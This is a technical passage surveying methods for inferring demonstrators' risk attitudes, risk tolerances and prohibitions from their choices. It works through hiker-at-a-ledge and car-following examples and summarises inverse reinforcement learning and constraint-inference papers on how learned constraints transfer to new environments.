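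A limit on risk can also require memory. Suppose a hiker accepts a total risk of at most 5% a day and comes to two ledges, each with a 3% chance of a fall. Crossing both would carry a risk of 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, so she crosses the first and goes round the second. On days when the first is closed, she crosses the second. Her choice at the second ledge depends on the risk she has already taken, even though nothing went wrong. With a limit of 5% per ledge, she would cross the second whether or not she had crossed the first. A budget on average cost doesn't require this kind of memory either, because the best policy can meet it by randomising in each state.

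People often earn by taking risks, so earnings and risks taken tend to rise together in ordinary records. An experimenter has to vary them separately, for example by leaving money on a safe stretch of the path on some days and closing the first ledge on others. If only the money changes the hiker's choice at the second ledge, that suggests a utility function. If only the closure does, that suggests a daily limit on risk, though a frightening first crossing could also make anyone more careful at the second without such a limit. If neither does, the remaining explanations are the per-step tolerance, the penalty, the prohibitions, exponential utility and risk measures that start afresh at each fork.

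### Demonstrations from several environments

Lazzati and Metelli use two gambles to show that utilities that fit the same demonstrator can predict different choices once the transition probabilities change. They also prove that changing the rewards can have the same effect, and that even in an unchanged environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility can fall short of the optimum by 1 or more under the other. The two utilities can also give the same policy values that differ by 1.

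A possible remedy, based on Proposition 4.5, is to show the learner all the demonstrator's deterministic optimal policies for every possible starting state, set of transition probabilities and reward function. If there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, only one utility then fits those policies.

The ledge example helps explain why this much information is enough. On the earlier scale, a fall has a utility of 0 and a free crossing has a utility of 100. If a walker is indifferent between the ledge and the detour at p = 0.03, she must assign the detour's total of −10 a utility of 97, because the ledge has an expected utility of 0.97 × 100. Seeing all her optimal policies reveals the exact probability at which she is indifferent. Changing the detour's total and repeating this step gives the utility of each other total along the curve.

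A learner that can choose p can locate the switch closely without demonstrations from every environment, which no learner will ever have. Each choice can halve the range of probabilities in which the switch must lie, so ten choices locate it to within about 0.001, provided the walker makes no mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli also saw signs in their simulations that more environments narrow the set of utilities that fit. Their search for a fitting utility worked best with very large steps when there was one environment, which they attribute to the large number of utilities that fitted. Much smaller steps could be better with several environments.

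The same procedure can show that expected utility is the wrong model. A walker with a tolerance of 0.02 switches at p = 0.02 whether the detour's total is −10 or −40. Expected utility would have to assign both totals a utility of 98, which is impossible if utility is strictly increasing. A walker who follows a ban on the ledge never switches, even at p = 0.

### Choosing the next question

A learner can find a single number by halving a range, but with many candidate explanations it needs a way to pick the question that would separate them best. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost for every outcome with a risk measure built from CVaRs at different levels. It sets the probabilities of the outcomes for each option, observes the demonstrator's choice and then designs the next question.

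Their first theorem states that for any two candidates on the list, some environment has no option that is best for both. For example, the original ledge costs 25 under CVaR at α = 0.2 and 12.5 at α = 0.4, so a detour that costs 18 separates the two. The theorem requires at least three different costs. With only two, every candidate prefers the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, so no question could reveal a risk attitude. The original fork meets this condition because its possible costs are 0, 10 and 100. A second theorem extends the result to long series of decisions, where the discount factor is also unknown.

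After each answer, the learner calculates every candidate's regret, which is the extra risk in the chosen option by that candidate's own measure. It then weights each candidate in proportion to exp(−k × total regret), where k is a learning rate, not the multiplier on a fall. Suppose the walker crosses when the detour costs 18. Crossing is the best choice under α = 0.4 but has a regret of 25 − 18 = 7 under α = 0.2. Cheng and colleagues scale costs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the regret 0.07. At their learning rate of 4, the answer lowers the relative weight of α = 0.2 by about 24%. They prove that even randomly chosen questions eventually bring the right candidate's weight to 1.

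The tests used simulated agents with three possible outcomes and two options. The learner had 36 candidates to consider and, in each of 25 runs, 500 environments to choose from. When it chose at random, it took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the agent. It needed far fewer when it chose environments in which the two leading candidates would each strongly regret the other's choice. A second rule, which averaged over all pairs of candidates, also worked much better than random choice. For long series of decisions, the two rules were about equally fast, but the second gave more consistent results.

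The learner can still become confident in a wrong explanation if the right one is missing from the list. In one test, the agent's CVaR parameter was 0.24 and the list had 21 evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues report that the designed questions eventually led the learner to the closest value, whereas random questions left it undecided, and they count this in favour of the designed questions. But 0.24 is halfway between two values on the list, 0.22 and 0.26, so staying undecided was arguably the better result.

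The same problem would arise with a rule-follower, because all the candidates are risk measures. The learner would settle on whichever risk attitude came closest to her choices. Someone could add tolerances and prohibitions to the list, and forks like those above would separate them, although the theorems don't cover such candidates. Choosing a barred option would also need to carry a large finite regret instead of an infinite one, because otherwise a single slip would permanently remove the prohibition from the list.

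Chen and colleagues choose questions for the driving studies, where the learner infers the driver's risk envelope. Their learner controls the car in front and can use the driver's costs to predict the direction in which the next demonstration will cut the set of possible distributions. It gives higher probability to manoeuvres whose predicted cuts point in unexplored directions. In one simulated example, it gave three disturbances probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. It drew the first, and the next demonstration removed a region that the original method still hadn't explored after 47 steps.

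For a fuller comparison, they generated six random pairs of systems and simulated experts and ran each method 30 times on every pair, with 100 steps per run. They tested each method's predictions on 200 further decisions. The active method converged faster and varied less between runs. The original method also did well in many runs but sometimes received a long series of demonstrations that added no new information.

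The evidence from people is much weaker. Participants followed a car whose manoeuvre could change every four seconds. Chen and colleagues looked back at one continuous session to see which manoeuvres the active method would have favoured. They didn't run separate sessions with and without active choice, because people were still getting used to the simulator and changed their driving between sessions. At the stage that produced the most important cut for one risk-seeking driver, the method would have given acceleration a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.38 and 0.20 for the other two manoeuvres. This slight preference doesn't show that the method would have learned faster.

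Active choice can also change how people behave. A leader that brakes more often to probe the driver teaches her that braking is common, so the envelope may change while the learner is measuring it. Chen and colleagues assume that the envelope stays fixed, though they acknowledge that people adapt.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among environments that share a reward but have different transition probabilities. Their learner first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a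 rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In new environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects from the old ones.

In one experiment, the learner could choose from 100 random mazes. A version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. In another experiment, with ten environments, choosing made no difference when all ten gave the same information about the reward, and it helped most when some were unlike the rest.

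The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the other places. The safety net at fork E similarly removes the usual reason for a choice to see whether another reason remains.

However, Villin and colleagues assume an expert who maximises expected reward, apart from a preference for some randomness. Their guarantee extends to experts who depart from this assumption, with an additional error proportional to what the expert loses by departing from it. A walker who gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5 departs from it substantially, and the method would treat her caution as part of the reward. Chen and colleagues consider only risk envelopes, so each of the three methods finds good questions within one family of explanations and assumes that family is the right one.

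### What several demonstrators add

Hikers on the same hillside may have very different attitudes to risk but are usually subject to the same rules. Suppose they agree about the costs but have values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of them take the detour at the original fork, but only one in eight do at fork B, where the detour costs 40. If a rule closes the ledge and everyone obeys it, they all take the detour at both forks. The learner can therefore check whether fewer hikers take the detour as its cost rises, which it couldn't do with a single hiker at a single fork.

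People may all avoid something even when no rule forbids it. Nobody wades through a freezing pond when there is a bridge, because everyone dislikes cold water. Hikers may likewise share an attitude to risk, especially if they are all mountain guides with the same training. Some rules also apply to only one person, such as a doctor's advice to stay off steep paths.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, present a method for separating shared prohibitions from individual preferences. The learner receives a mixture of trajectories without knowing who produced which. It assumes that:

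- the number of types of demonstrator is known
- each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features
- the same prohibitions apply to everyone and have no exceptions

The method alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type and updating each type's preferences. During the update, it also bans unvisited states, as long as each ban makes all the trajectories together sufficiently more likely.

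Shah and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with 20 trajectories, half from an expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. Neither expert was allowed to enter water. The method learned both preferences and correctly identified water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary tiles that neither expert had any reason to visit. On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean squared error of its constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

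Separating the types doesn't seem to have produced this improvement. In a further test with 50 random data sets, the error was 0.023 when the method allowed for two types and 0.027 when it treated everyone as the same type. That difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across data sets, which was above 0.03 for both versions. Every data set came from two types of expert, so the version with two types should have had an advantage.

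The test also can't show whether the method distinguishes a rule from a dislike, because both simulated experts disliked water and were also barred from it. The method learned both a negative weight for water and a ban. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for adding a ban is too low, the method will treat a tile the experts merely disliked as banned.

Risk attitude plays no part in their experiment, because the experts differed only in which terrain they preferred and the result of every move was certain. A version for the ledge would need random outcomes, a separate α for each type, and a way to represent tolerances, which Shah and colleagues list among the things their method doesn't support. It would also still need forks such as B and E, because if the data showed every hiker taking the detour at a single fork with a single trade-off, a mixture of cautious types would explain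 the detours about as well as a rule.

### Mistakes

The tests above assume that people always choose what they prefer. Under the exponential choice model used earlier, mistakes are common when two options are nearly equal. At fork C, the walker with a tolerance assigns 8 to the ledge and 10 to the detour, so she takes the detour by mistake about 12% of the time. The CVaR walker is only about eight times as likely as she is to take it.

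A crossing at fork C is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive if people sometimes take a wrong turning. If that happens on 2% of journeys, one crossing favours a tolerance over CVaR by about 44 to 1. A second crossing raises this to almost 2,000 to 1, provided the mistakes are independent. A question whose answer would exclude an explanation is therefore worth repeating.

The experimenter can also widen the margin by reducing the penalty for falling at fork C from 800 to 400. The walker with a tolerance then assigns the ledge only 4 and hardly ever goes round by mistake. But a walker with α between 0.4 and 0.5 also crosses, so this clearer test rules out fewer explanations.

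Cheng and colleagues discuss ways of handling people's mistakes. One is to favour questions that have an obvious answer under each candidate. Another is a Bayesian model in which people choose riskier options less often, and the learner estimates both their reliability and their risk attitude. They leave open whether the learner would always find the right candidate under such a model. They also prove that when the costs are known, a single question with enough options can identify the right candidate from a finite list, but they note that people may choose badly when given too many options.

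### False beliefs about the odds

Misjudged probabilities are a more serious problem. The risk-neutral walker who believed that the ledge gives way one time in four matched the CVaR walker at the original fork, and the match can extend to other forks. If she thinks every fall is five times as likely as it is, up to a maximum of certainty, she assigns the ledge a cost of

L × min(5p, 1),

which is exactly its CVaR at α = 0.2. Her choices match the CVaR walker's at all five forks, and no change to p, L or d would separate them.

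A bet can distinguish a walker who overestimates the danger from a CVaR walker. Suppose the original ledge gives way under a test weight as often as under a walker, and a ticket costing 10 pays 100 if it gives way under the weight. The walker who overestimates the danger believes the ticket is worth 25 and buys it. The CVaR walker knows that it pays only one time in twenty and that in the worst fifth of cases she loses her 10, so she refuses. Telling both walkers the true odds would also distinguish them if they believe the figures, because the first would start using the ledge and the second would keep going round.

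False beliefs also affect the tests for prohibitions. A walker who doesn't trust the safety net at fork E and thinks she has a 3% chance of being hurt will go round if she tolerates at most a 2% chance, or if she minimises CVaR at α = 0.2. The learner would wrongly conclude that she has a rule against the ledge. Letting her throw a heavy pack into the net first would make the test more reliable.

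### Asking the demonstrator

The experimenter could also ask the demonstrator. Questions are particularly useful for situations like fork D, which would be unsafe to set up with a real cliff. They can also reveal a rule directly, and unlike a person's α, a rule often has a source that someone else can check, such as a sign or the owner of the land.

Demonstrators' stated reasons still need to be checked against their behaviour. People may give a rule as the reason for a choice they made out of caution, because a rule is easier to explain. If a hiker says that the ledge is forbidden but crosses it when the detour costs 40, she was either weighing the rule against the cost of the detour or never following it.

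## What does each explanation make an agent do in new states?

Even well-chosen questions usually leave a learner with more than one explanation, and its agent then has to act in states nobody has demonstrated. The choice of explanation can matter a lot there, as in the earlier example from Liu and colleagues with two paths worth 10 and 9. The demonstrator avoided the shorter path, which passes through a state s\*. When the reward for the longer path fell, the agent that had learned a penalty for s\* went through it, while the agent that had learned a ban stayed out.

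A larger penalty only means that the reward for the longer path must fall further before the agent enters s\*. Any penalty above 1 reproduces the demonstrations, but even with a penalty of 1,001, the agent enters s\* once that reward falls by more than 1,000.

Liu and colleagues point out that the constraint in this example doesn't depend on the rewards or the transition probabilities. That is true of a ban on a place, but other limits depend on the probabilities, the length of the task or the alternatives. (As before, the sums on invented examples are the author's own arithmetic.)

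### New probabilities

The driver kept a gap of 2.6 behind a leader that braked with probability 0.1. If a new leader brakes with probability 0.01, the agent's gap depends on how the learner represented the driver's caution. A risk envelope with fixed limits of 0 and 0.4 still gives a gap of 2.6 because it doesn't use the true probability. CVaR at α = 0.25 multiplies the true probability by up to four, so its upper limit falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the gap falls to 1 + 4 × 0.04 = 1.16.

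| What the learner stored | Gap when the leader brakes with probability 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed envelope from 0 to 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 2.6 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Sixfold penalty on braking | 2.6 | 1.23 | 4.43 |
| Rule against gaps below 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Risk neutrality, for comparison | 1.4 | 1.04 | 3 |

At a probability of 0.01, a gap of 2.6 has an average cost of 2.59, compared with 0.16 for the best gap. At 0.5, an agent that learned a fixed envelope from a careful driver follows slightly more closely than a risk-neutral driver would, because the envelope no longer contains the true probability.

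However, multiplying the true probability makes sense only if the demonstrator knew it. The participants in the driving simulator didn't know the odds, and Singh and colleagues fitted fixed limits to their behaviour. A driver who hasn't noticed that the new leader rarely brakes will stay at 2.6, so the fixed envelope may predict her behaviour better at first. An agent that knows the new odds has no reason to copy her mistake.

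Constraints can be out of date in the same way. Suppose a bridge was safe during the demonstrations but now has a 10% chance of collapsing. Crossing it isn't on the learned list of barred actions, so an agent that follows the list crosses. An agent that stored a risk tolerance of 2% and knows the new probability refuses to cross.

Some learned constraints also depend on how well the agent can control its movements, because they cover every state from which failure is unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and 100 metres on ice, where it can brake at only 2. An agent that learned its constraint on the dry road would treat 30 metres from a wall as safe on ice, even though it could no longer stop in time.

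*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* includes a test with a robot that can stop instantly, so failure is unavoidable only from states inside the obstacle. The constraint against entering those states would also apply to any other robot that can stop instantly.

Conditions may also change what the demonstrator considers acceptable. In Liu and colleagues' highway-merging example, drivers can leave less distance in slow, dense traffic and good weather than in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather. If all the demonstrations come from sunny days, a learner can infer a distance but not whether it depends on the weather.

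### Longer tasks

Suppose a learner infers a risk tolerance of 2% from journeys with one dangerous step each, and an agent then faces a journey with 50 independent dangerous steps. If the tolerance applies to each step, an agent that takes a 2% risk every time has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of at least one violation. If it applies to the whole journey and the agent divides the risk equally, each step may carry a risk of only about 0.04%. The demonstrations fit both readings, so an agent that guesses wrong accepts about fifty times too much or too little risk per step.

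A discounted budget can become looser as the task gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.95, a harm at step 50 counts only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 times as much as one at the start, so if the only danger comes at step 50, a budget of 0.02 permits a 26% chance of harm. The short demonstrations would hardly have revealed this, because discounting makes little difference over one or two steps.

A risk-averse agent's choices also depend on whether it evaluates risk for each hazard separately or for the whole journey. Suppose a path has 50 loose stones, each with a 1% chance of causing an injury that adds a loss of 100 but doesn't end the journey. If a walker applies CVaR at α = 0.2 to each stone separately, she assigns each a loss of 5 and the path a loss of 250. If she applies it to the journey's total loss, she averages the worst fifth of journeys, which have a mean of about 1.5 injuries, and gets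 about 153. She would therefore take a stone-free path with a loss of 200 if she evaluated each stone separately, but not if she evaluated the whole journey. With a single stone, both calculations give 5, so a learner could not tell from one-stone demonstrations which she used.

### Danger on every route

Suppose a landslide has left the detour with a 2.5% chance of the same fall, while the chance on the ledge is still 5%. Taking the detour still incurs a loss of 10. CVaR at α = 0.2 assigns 25 to the ledge and 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 to the detour, so an agent with that risk attitude takes the detour. The fivefold penalty gives the same numbers.

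Neither route meets a tolerance of 0.02 or a rule against any chance of a fall. The constrained problem then has no solution, and the agent needs a fallback rule. If it chooses the lowest chance of a fall, it takes the detour. If it drops the constraint and minimises expected cost, it takes the ledge, which has an expected cost of 5, compared with 12.5 for the detour. It could also turn back. McPherson and colleagues' floor would raise the tolerance to 0.025, which permits only the detour. Demonstrations rarely include such a state, so they don't show which fallback the demonstrator would use, and the designer has to choose.

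If the designer doesn't choose, the training algorithm may do so by accident. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the equivalence between constrained problems and their Lagrangian form under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. After the landslide, no policy satisfies a budget of 0.02. An algorithm that raises the penalty λ whenever the agent exceeds the budget will raise it forever. The agent uses the ledge until λ passes 300, because

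5 + 0.05λ = 12.5 + 0.025λ at λ = 300,

and then switches to the detour. If the software caps λ at 100, the agent stays on the more dangerous route.

A control barrier function can help an agent avoid such a situation. It defines a region of states in which at least one available action always keeps the system inside it. If a proposed action would take the system out of the region, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that wouldn't. An agent that starts inside the region won't run out of permitted actions, as long as the barrier function is correct and the real dynamics match the model. But the filter can't guarantee safety if a change in the world, such as a landslide, leaves the agent without a safe action.

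### Larger rewards

Suppose someone pays walkers R just for stepping onto the original ledge. This reduces the ledge's cost from 25 to 25 − R for both the walker with α = 0.2 and the one with the fivefold penalty, so each takes the ledge once R exceeds 15. No payment persuades the walker with a tolerance of 0.02 or the walkers with prohibitions.

If the payment R depends on a safe crossing, the first two walkers need different amounts to cross. In the worst fifth of crossings, a quarter are falls and three quarters are safe, so the CVaR is 25 − 0.75R, and the walker who uses CVaR crosses only if R exceeds 20. The walker with the fivefold penalty weights the payment by its full probability, which gives 25 − 0.95R, so she crosses once R exceeds about 15.8.

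Some risk-averse walkers would refuse any payment of this kind. A walker with α = 0.05 considers only the worst 5% of crossings, which are all falls, so the payment makes no difference. A utility function with an upper limit can have the same effect. Suppose a fall has a utility of 0, the detour 97 and a safe crossing without payment 100, and no payment can raise the utility above 101. Crossing the ledge then has an expected utility of at most 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, so the walker still takes the detour. Refusing a large payment therefore doesn't prove that a walker is following a rule.

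Whether an agent should refuse to use the ledge depends on what the reward represents. If it represents rescuing an injured hiker, an agent that wrongly inferred a ban on the ledge will leave the hiker there. If the reward is 1,000 only because a programmer mistyped 10, an agent with a penalty will use the ledge on every journey and fall on one in twenty, while an agent with a constraint will stay off it.

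### Utilities that fit only the old task

A learner can identify the right type of explanation and still have the wrong version of it. In the two gambles from Lazzati and Metelli, for example, utilities that fitted the same demonstrator predicted different choices once the probabilities changed.

At the ledge, the same thing can happen when only the rewards change. Suppose a fall has a utility of 0 and a free crossing 100, so the ledge has an expected utility of 95. One utility function assigns 99 to a loss of 10 and 96 to a loss of 40, while another assigns them 97 and 70. Both functions are concave and explain the original detour, which has a loss of 10. If that loss rises to 40, the walker will still go round under the first function but will take the ledge under the second.

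Lazzati and Metelli prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. They note that a learner could imitate the demonstrator in the old environment by copying her policy directly, without learning her utility. But a copied policy gives an agent no separate description of her risk attitude to use in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli argue for learning risk attitude separately from reward partly because this makes her choices in new situations easier to predict.

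### Is a corrected reward enough?

Within one environment, a constraint and a suitable penalty can produce the same behaviour, so a learner may not need the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary IRL is often enough. Standard constraint inference has three nested searches, for a cost function, a multiplier λ and a policy. Suppose the candidate cost functions form a convex cone, which here means that multiplying any candidate by a nonnegative number gives another candidate. The cost function can then absorb λ, so λ needs no separate search. The two remaining searches amount to IRL with part of the reward already known.

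Hugessen and colleagues report that their simpler method matches or outperforms earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks. They also recommend practical changes, such as keeping the learned costs positive so that they can only discourage actions, and estimating the value of rewards and costs separately. One intended use is replacing human control of systems such as power networks. The learner would start from records of the operators' safe but possibly inefficient decisions, and should act more efficiently within the same limits.

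Yue and colleagues compare this approach, which they call inverse reward correction, with learning an explicit constraint, and find that reward correction needs fewer samples. Their upper bounds on the number of samples differ by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, but the bounds also contain other constants and may overstate what either method needs in practice.

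Learning explicit constraints takes more work than learning reward corrections because the learner has to decide which actions need a cost. To do this, it estimates how much more reward each action would earn than the demonstrator's choice. A learner of reward corrections only has to make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

But reward corrections are less reliable in new environments. According to Yue and colleagues, a transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, whereas a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel a reward correction. The survey's example shows this for a change in rewards. For a change in dynamics, suppose the original paths are worth 10 and 9, with a correction of −1.5 for entering s\*. If the shorter path now enters s\* only half the time, its expected value is 10 − 0.75 = 9.25, which is more than 9, so the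 agent takes it. An agent that must avoid any chance of entering s\* still takes the longer path.

Yue and colleagues also give a condition on how similar two environments must be for a transferred cost function to produce a nearly optimal policy. A safe policy can still perform poorly, since an agent that never moves satisfies many constraints.

These results don't contradict the findings of Hugessen and colleagues, since reward correction may well be the better choice for an agent that will stay in its original environment. Turning a learned correction into a constraint afterwards is hard because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it requires the right value of λ, and finding that value is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

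*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops the assumption that the learner knows the demonstrators' rewards. It proves that its method, CoCoRL, guarantees safety and that IRL can't. Such a guarantee is possible because, if several demonstrators keep their expected costs within a budget, a random mixture of their policies does too, since its expected cost is an average of theirs. An agent that only uses such mixtures stays within the budget without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. But this argument doesn't cover an environment with different dynamics, where even the demonstrators' own policies may be unsafe.

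### Experiments with learned constraints

Jang and colleagues tested whether a constraint learned with one object on a tray would work with other objects. Their method infers an overall reward from the demonstrations, then divides it into a task reward, which can use only features the designer has marked as relevant to the task, and a remainder, which becomes the constraint. To avoid leaving any of the task in the remainder, it searches for the task reward that explains as much of the demonstrator's behaviour as possible.

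The training data were 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object that was not allowed to tilt more than 15 degrees. The tests used 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half had starts and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. With new objects, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and its lead over the next best method reached 72%. Three other methods performed similarly to one another with familiar starts and goals, but did much worse with new objects. Jang and colleagues suspect that these methods' constraints still contained parts of the original task. They also showed a real robot arm carrying a T-shaped object after training with a bar-shaped one.

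This is good evidence that a real constraint can transfer. But the demonstrations came from a policy trained with a hand-written tilt limit, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the demonstrator is only cautious. A waiter who keeps the tray within 5 degrees because he worries about spills could leave the same kind of remainder. The method sets its limit at the highest learned cost in the demonstrations, so it would turn his habit into a constraint. The limit applies at every moment, so at least it doesn't loosen on longer journeys.

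The control-barrier paper starts with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. Its algorithm infers a constraint from the places where the expert departs from that controller, then uses the constraint to train a safety filter. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal, and includes a filter trained with the true safety labels for comparison.

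| System | Filter from the learned constraint | Filter from the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at a fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint did nearly as well as the true labels except with the quadrotor drone. A slower version of the training reduced the drone's collision rate to 9.3%. The tests used the same dynamics as the training, so they show that the filters worked from various starting positions but not that the filters would work in changed environments.

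The method also has trouble with overly cautious demonstrators. If the expert departs from the goal-seeking controller where following it would have been safe, the learner marks those safe states as forbidden. An expert who stays unnecessarily far from every obstacle would therefore lead the learner to infer an oversized constraint.

Demonstrations from several tasks can correct some of this. With a single task, a learner can bar every state the expert didn't visit without contradicting the data. If the expert passes through some of those states in a second task, the learner can conclude that they are allowed. The paper cites earlier work in which demonstrations from several tasks with the same dynamics and constraint gave a tighter estimate of the constraint.

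In places that no demonstrator visited on any task, the agent's behaviour depends largely on the method's design. Methods that prefer the smallest constraint leave most unvisited places open. In the control-barrier paper's obstacle test, the expert stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint also forbade the area farther away. An agent trained with the first kind of method would walk into an unfamiliar valley and one trained with the second would refuse, although neither had evidence about how the demonstrator would treat it.

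### Acting while unsure

An agent can assign probabilities to several explanations instead of choosing one. On the firmer ledge, the probability of a fall is 0.01, a fall carries a loss of 100 and the detour carries a loss of 10. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to CVaR at α = 0.2, 0.4 to a tolerance of 0.02 and 0.2 to a prohibition on the ledge. Let K be how much worse the ledge is than the detour if the prohibition is real.

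| Explanation | Probability | Cost of the ledge | Cost of the detour | Advantage of the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance constraint | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Prohibition | 0.2 | K more than the detour | 10 | −K |

The expected advantage of the ledge is

0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.2K = 5.6 − 0.2K,

so the agent should take the detour once breaking a real prohibition costs more than 28. This is a net figure. If the 9 that the agent saves by taking the ledge still counts as a benefit when the ledge is forbidden, the violation itself has to cost more than 37.

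The threshold depends heavily on the probability of a prohibition. If that probability is q and the other two explanations remain equally likely, the threshold is 7(1 − q)/q. It falls to 7 when q is 0.5 and rises to 693 when q is 0.01.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knows the size of the tolerance. The original detour showed only that any tolerance was below 0.05. If every value from 0 to 0.05 is equally likely, the tolerance has a one-in-five chance of being below 0.01, which would bar this ledge too. The total probability that the ledge is barred is then 0.28, and the expected advantage in the other cases is 0.4 × 5 + 0.32 × 9 = 4.88. If breaking a tolerance is as bad as breaking a prohibition, the threshold drops from 28 to about 17.

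A more basic objection is that giving violations a finite negative value turns a prohibition back into a penalty. An infinite negative value is no better, because the agent could then never take any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of being forbidden. The agent could instead refuse any action whose probability of being forbidden exceeds a fixed limit, such as 5%. It would then take the detour here without needing a value for K. But this rule ignores how bad each violation would be, so it treats walking on someone's lawn the same as entering a minefield.

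### Asking before acting

When K is large, the agent goes round even though the ledge is probably allowed, so it would benefit from asking. Suppose K is 50 and the agent can find out reliably whether the ledge is forbidden. It will learn 80% of the time that the ledge is allowed, and then save 7 on average. The expected saving is therefore 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

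If K is 20, the agent would take the ledge without asking, with an expected advantage of 1.6. An answer raises this to 5.6, so the answer is worth 4. In general, the answer is worth 0.2K up to K = 28 and 5.6 above that. An agent that expects to meet the same fork a hundred times can reuse the answer each time, so asking would be worthwhile even with a penalty of several hundred.

Answers can be wrong. Suppose the person asked fails to mention a ban on the ledge one time in ten, but never invents one. There is then a 2% chance that the ledge is forbidden and the agent hears that it is allowed. At K = 50, this reduces the value of asking from 5.6 to 4.6. Above K = 280, the agent shouldn't take the ledge even after hearing that it is allowed.

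People may find it easier to compare two recorded journeys than to state a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers constraints from such comparisons. The popular Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. According to the paper, this model leads learners to underestimate risk because it doesn't capture that safety costs are asymmetric and occasionally very large.

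Part of the difficulty is that, in the usual form of the model, a difference of 5 already means that people choose the safer journey 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 50 raises this only to almost exactly 100%. If fifty people all prefer the detour, the learner can't tell whether they see the ledge as a bad idea or a catastrophe, and the value of K depends on which. The learner could ask how large a saving would justify using the ledge, or whether any saving would.

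The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A walker can stand at the fork, but a car in fast traffic can't stop to ask whether it may use the gravel verge. Its designers would have to ask about the verge, and any other situations they can foresee, before the journey.
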